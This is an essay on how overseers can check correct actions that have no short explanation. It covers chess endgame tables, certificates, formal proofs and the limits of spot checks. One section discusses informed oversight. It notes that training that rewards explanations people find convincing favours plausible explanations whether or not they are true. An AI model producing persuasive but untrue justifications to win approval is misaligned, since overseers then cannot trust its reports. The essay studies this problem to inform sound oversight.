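# Overseeing correct AI actions that have no short explanation

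## When a correct action has no short explanation

Some actions are correct for reasons that nobody can state briefly. A computer finds them by searching very many possibilities, and the only justification is that the search covered the alternatives and all of them were worse. The overseer, meaning the person, institution or program that must decide whether to accept such an action, has no explanation to judge and must instead rely on a check of the search program, data delivered with the answer, a machine-readable proof, or the record of a structured dispute. Mathematicians, software engineers, aviation authorities and transplant programmes already depend on such checks, and some researchers want to require them of AI systems that act in the world.

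Chess provides an example. An endgame table (or tablebase) is a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces. Programmers build it by working backwards from checkmate. In *Can We Solve Chess One Day?*, Regan (2010) looked up a position that could have arisen in that year's world championship match, with a king, two rooks and a pawn for White against a king and queen. White can force checkmate in 99 moves, but only one first move keeps the win: the king steps from f2 to g2. The move neither gives check nor advances the pawn that White needs to promote. Regan, a computer scientist and international master, called it "a move neither of us understands". Forty-three moves later in the same line, White uses three rook moves to reach the same position, but with Black to move. Strong players know this technique, but Regan had no idea why it was needed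 there. The only explanation available for moving the king to g2 is that the table covers every other move and none of them wins.

### The vocabulary of checking

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | An account of why an action is right that a competent person can follow and use to judge it | "The knight move wins because it attacks the king and the queen at once" |
| Exhaustive search | A computation that covers every relevant possibility, directly or by argument, before giving its answer | The construction of an endgame table |
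| Certificate | Data delivered with an answer that lets a checker confirm the answer without repeating the search | The factors 83 and 97, delivered with the claim that 8,051 is not prime |
| Checker | A program, ideally small and simple, that accepts or rejects a certificate or proof | A program that multiplies 83 by 97 and compares the result with 8,051 |
| Soundness | The property that a checker never accepts a false claim | The multiplying program lacks it if it lets 1 count as a factor, since every prime would then pass as "not prime" |
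| Formal proof | A proof written out so fully that a program can check every step | A derivation of 2 + 2 = 4 from the definitions of the numbers and of addition |
| Proof assistant | Software in which people or programs write and check formal proofs | Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL4, Isabelle |
| Kernel | The small part of a proof assistant that alone decides whether a proof is valid | An AI model may write a Lean proof by guesswork; if one step is wrong, the kernel rejects it |
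| Specification | The precise statement of what a proof or guarantee must establish, which a person must still compare with what they meant | "The output is in ascending order", which a sorting program can satisfy by returning an empty list |
| Trusted base | Everything that must be correct for a check to mean what it says | For the factor check: the claim as written, the multiplying program, its compiler and the processor |

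A formal proof can pass every check and still explain nothing. Formal proofs also tend to be longer than the proofs people write for each other. The ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow suspects in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that it is very large in his field. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. One, which came with a formal proof in Lean, was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing claim about how hard it is even to approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by a human.

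After the Lean check, the main remaining uncertainty is whether the specification is correct. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch expects people to find some bugs in Lean but considers mistranslation the real issue. Whoever translates a theorem into Lean may translate it wrongly, and Lean then verifies a different theorem from the intended one.

### Three situations that look alike

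When an overseer receives a correct answer without a usable reason, a short justification may not exist, may exist but not have been found, or may rest on concepts people do not have.

A simple reason for a correct result can turn up soon after the result itself, so not having one at first doesn't show that none exists. This happened with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a Lean proof. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of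 the best bounds. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) pointed to an even simpler refutation.

Missing concepts are harder to diagnose. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that OpenAI's proof felt like the work of someone on psychedelics. The proof might read that way because it uses ideas no human has had. It might equally be badly written, since according to Gasarch's post, Fortnow had asked Anthropic's model Claude for a better-written version and got one within two weeks.

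The next step depends on why there is no short explanation. If a short reason exists but nobody has found it yet, further research or a request for a cleaner proof can bring it out. If people lack the concepts to understand the reason, they have to learn them first, which may take years. If no short reason exists, all of this effort is wasted. The overseer usually has to decide before anyone knows which case applies, so it helps that checking the answer works in all three.

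### Short rules and long reasons

The usual measure of how briefly an object can be described is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. In symbols, $K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$, where $U$ is some fixed programming language and $|p|$ is the length of $p$. A string of a million zeros has a very low Kolmogorov complexity. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a high one, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

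By this measure an endgame table is a simple object. The complete set of six-piece tables filled 1.2 terabytes in compressed form in 2010, but Regan pointed out that the rules of chess, which fit on half a page, determine all of it. One more line specifies the part that matters for a given position. The winning move takes only a handful of characters to write, but its derivation from the rules is long. Regan calls a string "computationally deep" if it has short descriptions but all of them take a long time to produce it. Nobody has proved that chess tables are deep in this sense, but Regan knew of no way to settle even a single position with appreciably less computation than working backwards by brute force.

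So the half-page of rules and the program that applies them describe the table completely but do little to explain any one entry. A person who watches the program run to the end learns that the king move wins, which they could have looked up in the table. They still cannot say why moving to the neighbouring square fails, or what would change if Black's queen stood one file over.

A game can have a large number of possible moves and still have a short explanation for every winning one. In nim, two players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. Fraenkel (2006) pointed out that a nim game of moderate size has more possible moves than chess but a very easy winning strategy. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and adds them column by column without carrying. A winning move is any move that makes the total zero. With heaps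 of 3, 4 and 5, the total is 2, and taking two tokens from the heap of 3 brings it to zero. This rule and its short proof explain every winning move in nim. Fraenkel judged it "rather unlikely" that chess has a similar rule that no one has found yet.

A short argument can also prove that a winning move exists without identifying it. In Hex, two players take turns filling the cells of a board, each trying to connect a pair of opposite sides, and no game can end in a draw. *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine, 2012) gives John Nash's proof that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a piece anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra piece never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy, though the proof doesn't show what it is.

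It is hard to prove that a particular answer has no short reason. Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal system has a limit above which it cannot prove the Kolmogorov complexity of any particular string to lie, although nearly all long strings do lie above it. By contrast, a computer could in principle find the length of a statement's shortest formal proof by trying every shorter text, but the number of texts doubles with each added bit. There is also no general theorem to rely on. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "unexplainability", the claim that some decisions of advanced AI systems have no accurate explanation that people could use, among the results that still lack a proof. The claim that no short reason exists for a single move, such as the king's step to g2, is therefore a well-supported guess.

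### What complexity theory proves and what it conjectures

Complexity theory has firmer results about whole families of questions. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve fast, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check fast. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many to try. Checking a proposed answer is easy, because 300 names form only 44,850 pairs and a program can look up each one.

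Sometimes a simple fact proves that no such group exists, for instance that no user has as many as 299 friends. In general, though, nobody knows a short certificate for claims of this form. Most theorists believe that some of them have none, but this is a conjecture. If P = NP, "no" answers would have short certificates too, and a computer could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Whether P = NP was still an open question in early December 2026.

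The claim that an action is the best one is hard to prove because it means that nothing better exists. Demaine gives an example from the board game Amazons, where deciding the outcome of certain endgames may lie outside NP because it is hard to prove that the opponent has no better strategy. In chess, a forced win for White means that White has a move such that, for every reply, White has another move such that, for every reply, and so on. Even if Black had only two replies each time, a 99-move win would branch into about 3 × 10²⁹ lines of play. Many of those lines reach the same positions, so a table of positions is far more compact than a list of variations.

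In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein extended chess to boards of n by n squares, with one king on each side and numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens that grow with the board. They proved that deciding who wins from an arbitrary position in this game is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and a complete problem is one to which every other problem in the class reduces. Theorists have also proved that EXPTIME contains problems outside P, so it is certain that no fast algorithm exists for chess on large boards. Demaine counts such results among the few true lower bounds in complexity theory.

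Every won position might still have a short certificate that a computer could check fast. Generalised chess would then lie in NP, and NP would equal EXPTIME, which theorists think very unlikely but have not ruled out. The theorem is also limited evidence about real games, because it concerns boards that grow without end and the worst positions on them. The ordinary board is finite, and plenty of positions have a one-sentence explanation. Regan notes that a generalised fifty-move rule, which ends games that go too long without progress, makes the problem complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory. Under that rule, even the claim that no fast algorithm exists is a conjecture.

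Conjectures of this kind sometimes fail. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and those results lost their support in October 2026. The chess theorem never depended on the hypothesis. Exhaustive search also remains necessary in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's faster algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers any input that will ever fit in a computer's memory.

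### The risk in demanding an explanation anyway

An overseer who refused every action that comes without an explanation would throw away the win in the chess position. This policy would also reward whoever can produce a plausible explanation. An annotator told to justify the king move could write that the king steps away from the queen's checks, but that sentence would sound just as good attached to a move that only draws. Similarly, if people reward a machine learning system for explanations they find convincing, training favours those explanations whether or not they are true.

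Experimental evidence supports the worry. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews studies in which an AI system advises a person who makes the final decision. Explanations often increased people's trust in the advice whether or not it was correct. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. In 21 of the 29 tasks they tabulated, the explanation did not allow this, and the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In three others, the team did outperform both, but so did teams in which the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so it was unclear whether the explanation had contributed. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both. The pattern is striking, but it is not a test of their argument, because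 Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results had been published.

Their central example is a maze. If the AI says only whether a route leads from the entrance to the exit, the person must either trust it blindly or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it, accept the answer when the route is valid, and work only on the mazes where it is not. This helps even if the AI is less accurate on average than the person. Like an NP certificate, a drawn route can prove that a solution exists but not that none does, so a route that runs through a wall does not show that the maze has no solution.

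Fok and Weld then change the question so that the maze has three exits and the AI must say which is nearest. Showing a route to the recommended exit no longer helps much, since the other two might be nearer. They conjecture that showing the shortest routes to all three exits would solve the problem. That seems too hopeful for large mazes, because the person would still have to trust that there are no shorter routes to the other exits. Overseers face this harder kind of question with endgame tables.

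Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the general problem informed oversight. The overseer should be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that the overseer can't understand. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. The same problem arises in training if overseers reward only actions whose good consequences they can foresee themselves, because the agent then has no incentive to use whatever else it knows.

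Arbital's *Informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes along with its action, but objects that the overseer would then need to understand something about how the agent thinks. The overseer doesn't need this for a sudoku, because the agent can justify its answer. An endgame table is also a fairly easy case, because it contains only results, so an overseer with good reason to trust the table has no hidden knowledge left to extract.

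### What an overseer can check instead

The simplest check is to look at the outcome. White can play the king to g2, follow the table and see whether it leads to mate. This tests the table only against the replies Black happens to choose, and it comes too late for any action that can't be undone. Ken Thompson, who did pioneering work on the five-piece tables, knew the problem from ordinary chess programs. In the introduction to Regan's post, Thompson explained that these programs were so hard to get right because each one examined a huge set of positions and then produced a single move. As long as the move was legal, the programmer had no sign of an error until the program unexpectedly lost.

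An overseer can also examine the search program. For chess, the program is short enough to read, and a second team can write its own version and compare the results. The overseer must then trust a lot, including the machines that ran the search and the disks that hold the answers. A certificate removes the need to trust most of this, because bugs in the search do not matter if a sound checker accepts the certificate. However, certificates that nothing better exists can be enormous, and in some cases nobody has one.

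A fourth possibility is to require proof only that an action is safe or good enough, which may be manageable even when a proof that it is the best action is not. For example, it is easy to check that a route leads out of the maze, but hard to check that it is the shortest. The drawback is that the overseer may approve an inferior action. Someone also has to specify what "safe" means, and the oversight then depends heavily on that specification.

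All of these checks are easier to apply to exhaustive search than to most of what AI systems do. A neural network typically chooses an action by learned judgement, which training has adjusted until the network's outputs score well, and does not go through the alternatives first. Fortnow observed in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that for the most part people can only study such networks by looking at their inputs and outputs. Even a deep search can't guarantee a correct answer if it stops early and estimates the rest. In the last game of the 2010 championship match, many chess programs evaluated Viswanathan Anand's 40th move as a blunder that allowed a draw, but Anand had seen a winning ending eleven moves ahead. When a neural network makes a baffling move, people have only its past record as a reason to trust the move, without the guarantee that a correctly built table gets from the way it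 was constructed.

Answers reached by learned judgement can still come with a guarantee if something else supplies it. An AI model may have found a Lean proof by intuition, but the kernel still checks it. A record of passing such checks seems to create trust that extends to proofs no kernel has checked. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote in late November that understanding the new solutions "might take us years". Because OpenAI and Anthropic had repeatedly backed their claims with Lean proofs, he now assumed that any proof directly from either company was correct unless he heard otherwise.

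## Chess endgame tables: checking an exhaustive search

In 1965, Richard Bellman proposed the backward method of building endgame tables, called retrograde analysis. Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis contained the earliest tables built by computer. The method takes only a few lines to state, yet programmers have published faulty tables several times.

### Working back from checkmate

The program lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It labels a position "lost in 0" if the player to move is in checkmate. It then labels a position "won in 1" if the player to move can give checkmate at once. A position is "lost in 2" if the player to move has at least one legal move and all of them lead to positions won in 1. An unlabelled position is "won in 3" if some move leads to a position lost in 2. The program continues until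 it can label no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws. The numbers count the moves of both sides, so "won in 3" is what chess players call mate in two.

Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has a king on c8, and White is to move. The program works its way up to this position as follows:

| White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
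| c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | Lost in 0 | Checkmate |
| c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | Lost in 0 | Checkmate |
| c6 | h7 | b8 | White | Won in 1 | The queen mates on b7 |
| c6 | h7 | d8 | White | Won in 1 | The queen mates on d7 |
| c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | Lost in 2 | Black can only go to b8 or d8 |
| c5 | h7 | c8 | White | Won in 3 | The king goes to c6, and no move mates at once |

A person can explain why this king move works, because from c6 the king protects the queen on either mating square. The program doesn't use this explanation and would label the position the same way if none existed.

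A capture leads to a position in a table with fewer pieces, so programmers build the smaller tables first. When a pawn is about to promote, the program also needs the tables for every piece the pawn could become. An error in a small table can therefore spread to all the larger tables that depend on it.

### The size of the tables and the reaction of players

Chess has about 424 trillion legal positions with seven pieces. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free tables for them in 2018, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on the chess site Lichess. The tables take up 18.4 terabytes in de Man's Syzygy format.

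In the longest forced mate with seven pieces, White mates on move 549. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who computes endgame tables, has a reservation about this record because White spends the first moves promoting a pawn to a knight, and the hard part begins only then (ChessBase, 2022). He prefers to count the moves until checkmate or until a capture or promotion that keeps the win. By this count, the longest win he found in eight-piece endgames without pawns took 584 moves, although many people had expected a win of over 1,000 moves with eight pieces. Such a win is of theoretical interest only, because it ignores the fifty-move rule (IRLchess, *Tablebase revelations*, 2026).

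A complete set of eight-piece tables would cover about 38 quadrillion positions, and Lichess' *Op1* describes it as "not on the horizon". Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas worked in 2025 to put a partial set online, which Lichess announced in February 2026. It covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file, except very lopsided ones. These are 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in games. The restriction also keeps the tables correct, because neither of the facing pawns can promote until something is captured, so every move either stays within the set or leads to an existing seven-piece table. For an ordinary ending with a rook and three pawns against a rook and a pawn, a program would need 175 eight-piece tables to allow for all promotions. If it considered only promotions to a queen, it would need eight, but some of its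 results would be wrong.

The moves baffle strong players. In 2000 the Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a 262-move mate and concluded that a grandmaster understands these moves no better than a beginner. "It's like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian," he wrote. Guy Haworth, who studies endgame data at the University of Reading, hoped that people could perhaps explain such lines with chess principles. Krabbé answered, "Very perhaps, I'm afraid." He had picked five positions, a hundred moves apart, from the 549-move win, and all five looked equally far from a win to him.

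The International Correspondence Chess Federation relies on the tables anyway. Since 2014 it has let players claim a win or a draw based on six-piece tables, and in 2020 it extended the rule to seven pieces.

### Why the depths prove the table

A table that stores the depth to mate is its own certificate. A checker only has to go through the table and confirm that every entry fits its neighbours:

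- A position has the label "lost in 0" exactly when it is checkmate.
- A position won in *n* has a move to a position lost in *n* − 1.
- A position lost in *n*, where *n* is above 0, has at least one legal move, and every move leads to a position won in fewer than *n*.
- A drawn position is either a draw by rule, such as stalemate, or has a move to another drawn position and no move to a lost one.

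Induction on *n* proves that every win and loss in such a table is correct. Positions lost in 0 are checkmates, so those entries are correct. If every win and loss with a number below *n* is correct, then so is every one with the number *n*. In a position won in *n*, the player can move to a position lost in *n* − 1, and that loss is correct, so the player can win. In a position lost in *n*, every move gives the opponent a win with a smaller number, and those wins are correct, so the position is lost.

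A player in a drawn position can always move to another drawn position, unless the game has already ended. The opponent then has no move that leaves the player in a lost position. So neither side can be forced to lose, and endless play counts as a draw. The checker can also confirm that each stated depth is exact by testing that no winning move is quicker and that the longest defence lasts that long.

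The checker still has to generate legal moves correctly and read the whole table, but it needs only one pass and never has to search more than one move ahead. Syzygy tables store the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move instead of to mate. The argument can be adapted to this number because captured pieces never return to the board and pawns never move backwards, so a game can contain only a limited number of captures and pawn moves.

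### Why wins and losses alone prove nothing

Tables that store only win, draw or loss are much smaller, but without the numbers the same test can accept a table that is entirely false. For example, the endgame with only two kings is always a draw. It has 3,612 legal positions with White to move and the same number with Black to move. A false table could record them all as wins for White, by labeling every position with White to move a win and every position with Black to move a loss. This table would pass the test, because each win has a move to a loss, and each loss has legal moves that all lead to wins.

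The false entries support one another in a circle, which can't happen when the table records depths. If White's position were won in 9, Black's next position would have to be lost in 8, the one after that won in at most 7, and so on down to a checkmate, which two bare kings cannot produce.

Something similar may have happened in checkers. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes the tables behind Chinook, a program that played at world-championship level. To save space, these tables recorded only wins, losses and draws. In October 2001 Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice computed their own tables, and a comparison revealed a few thousand false entries in Chinook's seven-piece tables, which had passed every verification test. Schaeffer and colleagues do not say what caused the error, but they observe that data can be internally consistent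 and still wrong, and that the best check is an independent computation.

Schaeffer and colleagues then built much larger tables and spent about 40% of the running time on verification. They twice offered to compare results with another group computing similar tables, but the group declined. They wrote "We do not know" about whether their own tables were correct.

By 2007 the team had tables for all 39 trillion checkers positions with up to ten pieces. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) combined these tables with a forward search from the opening position and proved that perfect play leads to a draw. This is a weak solution, which includes a strategy that never loses from the start of the game but not the right result for every position. A strong solution covers every position, as a chess endgame table does for its set of pieces. Circular play also complicated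 the forward search, because the value of some draws depends on the moves that led to them, so the team had to develop an improved algorithm.

Other groups have verified important parts of the proof, though the team expected some sceptics to remain. Checking all of it takes a good deal of computing, because the team stored the top of the proof tree and discarded the searches below it to save disk space. The main program sent about 15 million positions out for such searches, and a full check would have to repeat at least the ones on which the final proof depends.

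### Why spot checks miss the error

An overseer who can't read hundreds of trillions of entries might test a random sample. This works if faults are common, but a single fault can corrupt a large part of a table and leave only one position that fails the test.

Suppose the program labels one drawn position "won in 1" although the player has no mating move. It will then label positions where the opponent can't avoid this one as losses, positions that lead to those as wins, and so on. Millions of entries may end up false, but each later one will be consistent with its neighbours. Checking entries against their neighbours would expose only the original error, because no move from that position gives checkmate.

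If one position among *N* fails, a random sample of *s* different positions finds it with probability *s*/*N*. The seven-piece tables have an *N* of about 4.24 × 10¹⁴, so a sample of a billion positions has a 1 in 424,000 chance of finding the failure. To have an even chance, the sample must cover half the table. If *k* positions fail, the chance of missing them all is roughly $e^{-sk/N}$, which becomes small only when the sample is several times larger than *N*/*k*.

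Comparing sampled entries with the true results would be better, since every false entry would then count as a failure. But someone has to compute the true results, and even a large sample can miss the errors. Chinook's seven-piece tables had about 35 billion entries. If 3,000 of them were false, checking a million random entries would have had about an 8% chance of finding at least one. Complexity theorists have found ways to rewrite a proof so that a few random checks are enough, but an endgame table is not written in that form.

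### Errors in real tables

Hurd and Haworth, in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, collected the errors that people had found in endgame tables. The most instructive is the KNNK bug, named after the endgame of king and two knights against king. White can't normally force mate there, but in a few positions Black is already checkmated or White can mate in one move. A table generator called FEG failed to record the checkmates in endgames where no win takes longer than one move. The bug affected seven four-piece and 35 five-piece tables, and then many of the six-piece tables that Bourzutschky was generating, before he noticed it. Random testing would rarely have turned up a win to check, because only 1,232 of the 11.5 million positions with two knights and White to move are wins.

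Other errors came from programmers simplifying the rules. In 1986 Ken Thompson warned that one of his tables was correct only if pawns always promoted to queens, and a later researcher found an "error" caused by this assumption. *Formally Verified Endgame Tables*, a 2013 lecture by Leslie-Hurd (formerly Hurd), also lists FEG tables in which pieces could jump over pawns.

A check can repeat the mistakes of the program it checks. Eugene Nalimov, whose tables became the most widely used, ran a separate consistency test on each table and caught some faulty ones. But the test shared 80% of its code with the generator, so an error in the shared code could have affected both. Nalimov's tables also agreed with those of another programmer, Christoph Wirth, on the number of positions in which either player would be worse off for having to move. Hurd and Haworth report that nobody had found an error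 in Nalimov's tables. Wirth's depths, however, were sometimes too large by one, and the matching totals had not revealed this error.

The computers failed too. While building the ten-piece checkers tables, Schaeffer and colleagues dealt with a faulty processor, bad memory, a disk crash and network errors. At least once a month, a file changed while they were copying it. They caught this by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, before and after each copy. Parts of the table still occasionally failed verification with no error in the logs. Compilers also converted 64-bit numbers to 32 bits without warning, which is dangerous when a table has more positions than a 32-bit number can represent.

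Users can misinterpret even a correct table. Hurd and Haworth describe a chess program that misreads the number of moves to the next capture as the number of moves to mate. The program then does not capture an undefended piece, because the capture starts a new phase with a larger number. In the 2002 computer checkers championship, faulty code for reading the tables made the program KingsRow lose a drawn game and, with it, its chance of the title. Hurd and Haworth recommend that every table carry a precise description of what its entries mean. Otherwise the user has to know, for instance, that chess tables leave out castling and that some ignore the fifty-move rule, so that a "win" in those tables may be a draw in a tournament.

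### Tables proved from the laws of chess

Comparing two tables shows only that they agree. In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, Hurd wanted to prove that a table follows from the laws of chess. He translated the official rules, leaving out pawns and castling, into about 60 logical definitions in the proof assistant HOL4. The definitions stay close to the wording of a beginner's book so that a reader can compare them with the rules. This check matters because a small omission can change the game. For example, without a condition that all pieces stand on the board, the definitions would describe chess on an infinite board.

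Let $B_n$ be the set of positions with Black to move in which White can force mate within *n* moves, and $W_n$ the set of positions with White to move from which White can reach $B_n$ in one move. Hurd's definitions then amount to this:

$$B_0 = \{\text{Black is in checkmate}\}$$

$$B_{n+1} = B_n \cup \{\text{Black has a legal move, and every legal move leads into } W_n\}$$

The condition that Black has a legal move excludes stalemate. Without it, the table would count stalemates as wins for White, because "every move leads into $W_n$" is automatically true when Black has no moves.

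Proving each entry separately would have taken far too long, so Hurd proved statements about whole sets of positions. He encoded each position as a string of bits and represented each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a network of yes-or-no tests that stores repeated parts only once. HOL4 used the diagram for one depth to prove that the diagram for the next depth was correct.

The proof assistant also prevented an easy mistake. With a king, queen and rook against a bare king, White needs at most six moves to win, and the computation stops producing new wins after six. That alone doesn't prove that no further wins exist, because Black might capture the queen, and White sometimes needs 16 moves to win with only the rook. HOL4 accepted the result only after Hurd had extended the calculation to 16 moves and shown that nothing changed after the sixth.

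The construction took 82.7 million steps in HOL4's kernel and just over five hours on an ordinary computer of the time. It covered every pawnless endgame with up to four pieces, about 400 million positions for each side to move, and the results agreed with Nalimov's. A theorem derived from the table can justify a single move. In an example from Leslie-Hurd, White has a king on d6 and a rook, and Black has a king on b8 and a bishop on g8. Moving the rook to f3 forces mate in 29, and every other move only draws. HOL4 can prove that the resulting position is won for White within 28 more moves.

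The overseer still had to trust more than the kernel. Every theorem carried the label "HOL+BDD" because it depended on both the rules of logic and calculations by BuDDy, a separate program for handling binary decision diagrams. The kernel did not check those calculations, so a bug in BuDDy could have produced a false theorem. The overseer also had to trust the 60 definitions, the software that ran HOL4 and the hardware.

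Hurd's method stopped at four pieces because BDDs do not compress sets of chess positions well enough, and each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by about 60. Hurd and Haworth thought verifying the program that generates the tables was more promising, since one proof would cover every table it produced, but they considered such a proof too much work for anything less than critical infrastructure.

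In October 2023 a programmer published such a generator, described in *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq*. It works for any finite two-player game that meets a few conditions, such as having a complete list of positions and a way to compute moves backwards. The proof shows that the table gives a player a win in *n* exactly when that player can force a win in *n* and no faster, and that a position is missing from the table exactly when it is a draw. The proof assumes that the data structure holding the entries behaves correctly, but it does not cover OCaml's data structure, which the finished program uses. The programmer tried the generator on an old Roman game in which three hunters surround a bear, and thought the approach probably would not work for chess beyond four pieces, even with several improvements.

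An overseer who doesn't need the fastest win can accept any strategy that always wins. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) describes ways to prove that a strategy for White wins from every relevant position.

Researchers have continued to solve small games completely. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) uses binary decision diagrams to build a full look-up table for Connect Four, which people had thought infeasible. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) covers a game small enough for anyone to repeat the search. A program searched all 15.8 million possible deals of the cards in 92 minutes on 20 processor cores, and its author published the code. Repeating a search of this size with independently written code is a practical alternative to a certificate.

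*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (November 2026) tests a neural network whose connections people set by hand, checking it position by position against the tables for two solved chess endgames. The tables show whether each of the network's answers is right, but the attempt to compress the tables into a circuit that a person could derive failed.

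## Attempts to turn the tables into human knowledge

At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson showed a table for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. It covered about four million positions, nearly all of them wins for the queen. Two strong players, the former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day, played the side with the queen against the table. Masters could normally count on winning this endgame against any human opponent, but Berliner and Day failed again and again. They wanted to know the key ideas behind the table's defence, but Thompson could not explain them, because the table held only positions and moves.

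*From Chinese Room to Human Window* (van Emden and Vellino, 2010) quotes this account from Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who thought the program lacked a "conceptual interface". Michie saw the same danger in industry. In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept the human operators as supervisors who could override the computer. The operators could not understand how the line behaved. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was working more accurately than they could. After they learned not to, they also failed to intervene when they should have.

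### The human window

Michie wanted programs that a person could both understand and carry out. A representation meets both conditions if it is small enough to remember and quick enough to work through, and Michie called the range of such representations the human window. Van Emden and Vellino compare four ways to play queen against rook, from pure memory to pure calculation:

| Form | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
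|---|---|---|
| A table with a move for every position | No, because the moves come without a purpose | Yes, by looking up the position |
| Rules that give a move for each class of positions | Yes, if the classes mean something to a player | Yes |
| Rules that give an intermediate goal for each class of positions, plus a short search for a way to reach it | Yes | Yes, if there are not too many goals |
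| The rules of chess and a search to the end of the game | Yes | No, because the search is too deep for human memory |

Berliner and Day hoped the answer would be an intermediate goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

For small endgames, a complete table and a full search from the rules are both practical. A 1977 table for king and pawn against king had only 98,304 entries. For the whole game of chess, van Emden and Vellino assume 10⁵⁰ legal positions and ten bytes for each, so a table would take 10⁵¹ bytes. A program with just the rules and a full search needs about 10⁴ bytes of code, but it would never finish in practice.

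Van Emden and Vellino argue that the two middle forms are also the cheapest. Each addition of memory to a slow program saves less time than the last, and each further compression of a large table adds more running time, so the cheapest suitable computer has moderate memory and moderate speed. Their curves illustrate this argument and don't come from measurements of programs. Even if they are right about cost, a program of moderate size can still be unreadable, because it could consist of compact rules whose conditions mean nothing to a player.

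### An endgame expert against the table

Michie thought that researchers had to find out for each task whether a human window exists. John Roycroft, an expert who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, had already passed a test of this kind. He believed he had mastered king and rook against king and knight, and when Kopec and Niblett tested him against a table in 1980, he made no inaccurate moves.

For a harder test, Roycroft chose king and two bishops against king and knight, an endgame that players had long assumed was generally a draw. At his suggestion, Thompson computed the table of about 250 million positions. It showed that the bishops win from all but a few elementary or bizarre positions. Roycroft prepared with as little access to the table as possible and then played against it. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that he could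 not master the whole endgame but achieved "at least partial mastery". The experiment had only one subject, who had seen little of the table beforehand, so it does not show how much he or anyone else could have learned with longer study.

Roycroft's notes on one of the longest wins show some of what he could and could not learn. He divided the win into five phases. White first frees a trapped king or bishop. Black then retreats to a defensive formation near a corner, which Kling and Horwitz had described in 1851. In the third phase, White aims for one of only four known positions in which Black's king has to leave the formation and can't rebuild it in any corner. A player can remember these positions and steer towards them. The fourth phase takes more than 20 moves. Roycroft found it in no textbook and described it as marked at times by "excruciating slowness and mystery". He said it ends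 with Black's king and knight at the edge of the board, but he gave no plan for getting there. In the fifth phase, the last dozen moves or so, Black loses the knight.

Michie and Hayes-Michie then turned to queen against two bishops, which they considered even less accessible. Roycroft sent 13 chess masters and analysts a 71-move win from the table and asked them to describe the main features of the play. Only three replied, all on condition of anonymity. One found no special phases, another put phase boundaries after moves 5, 24 and 60, and the third put them after moves 10 and 43.

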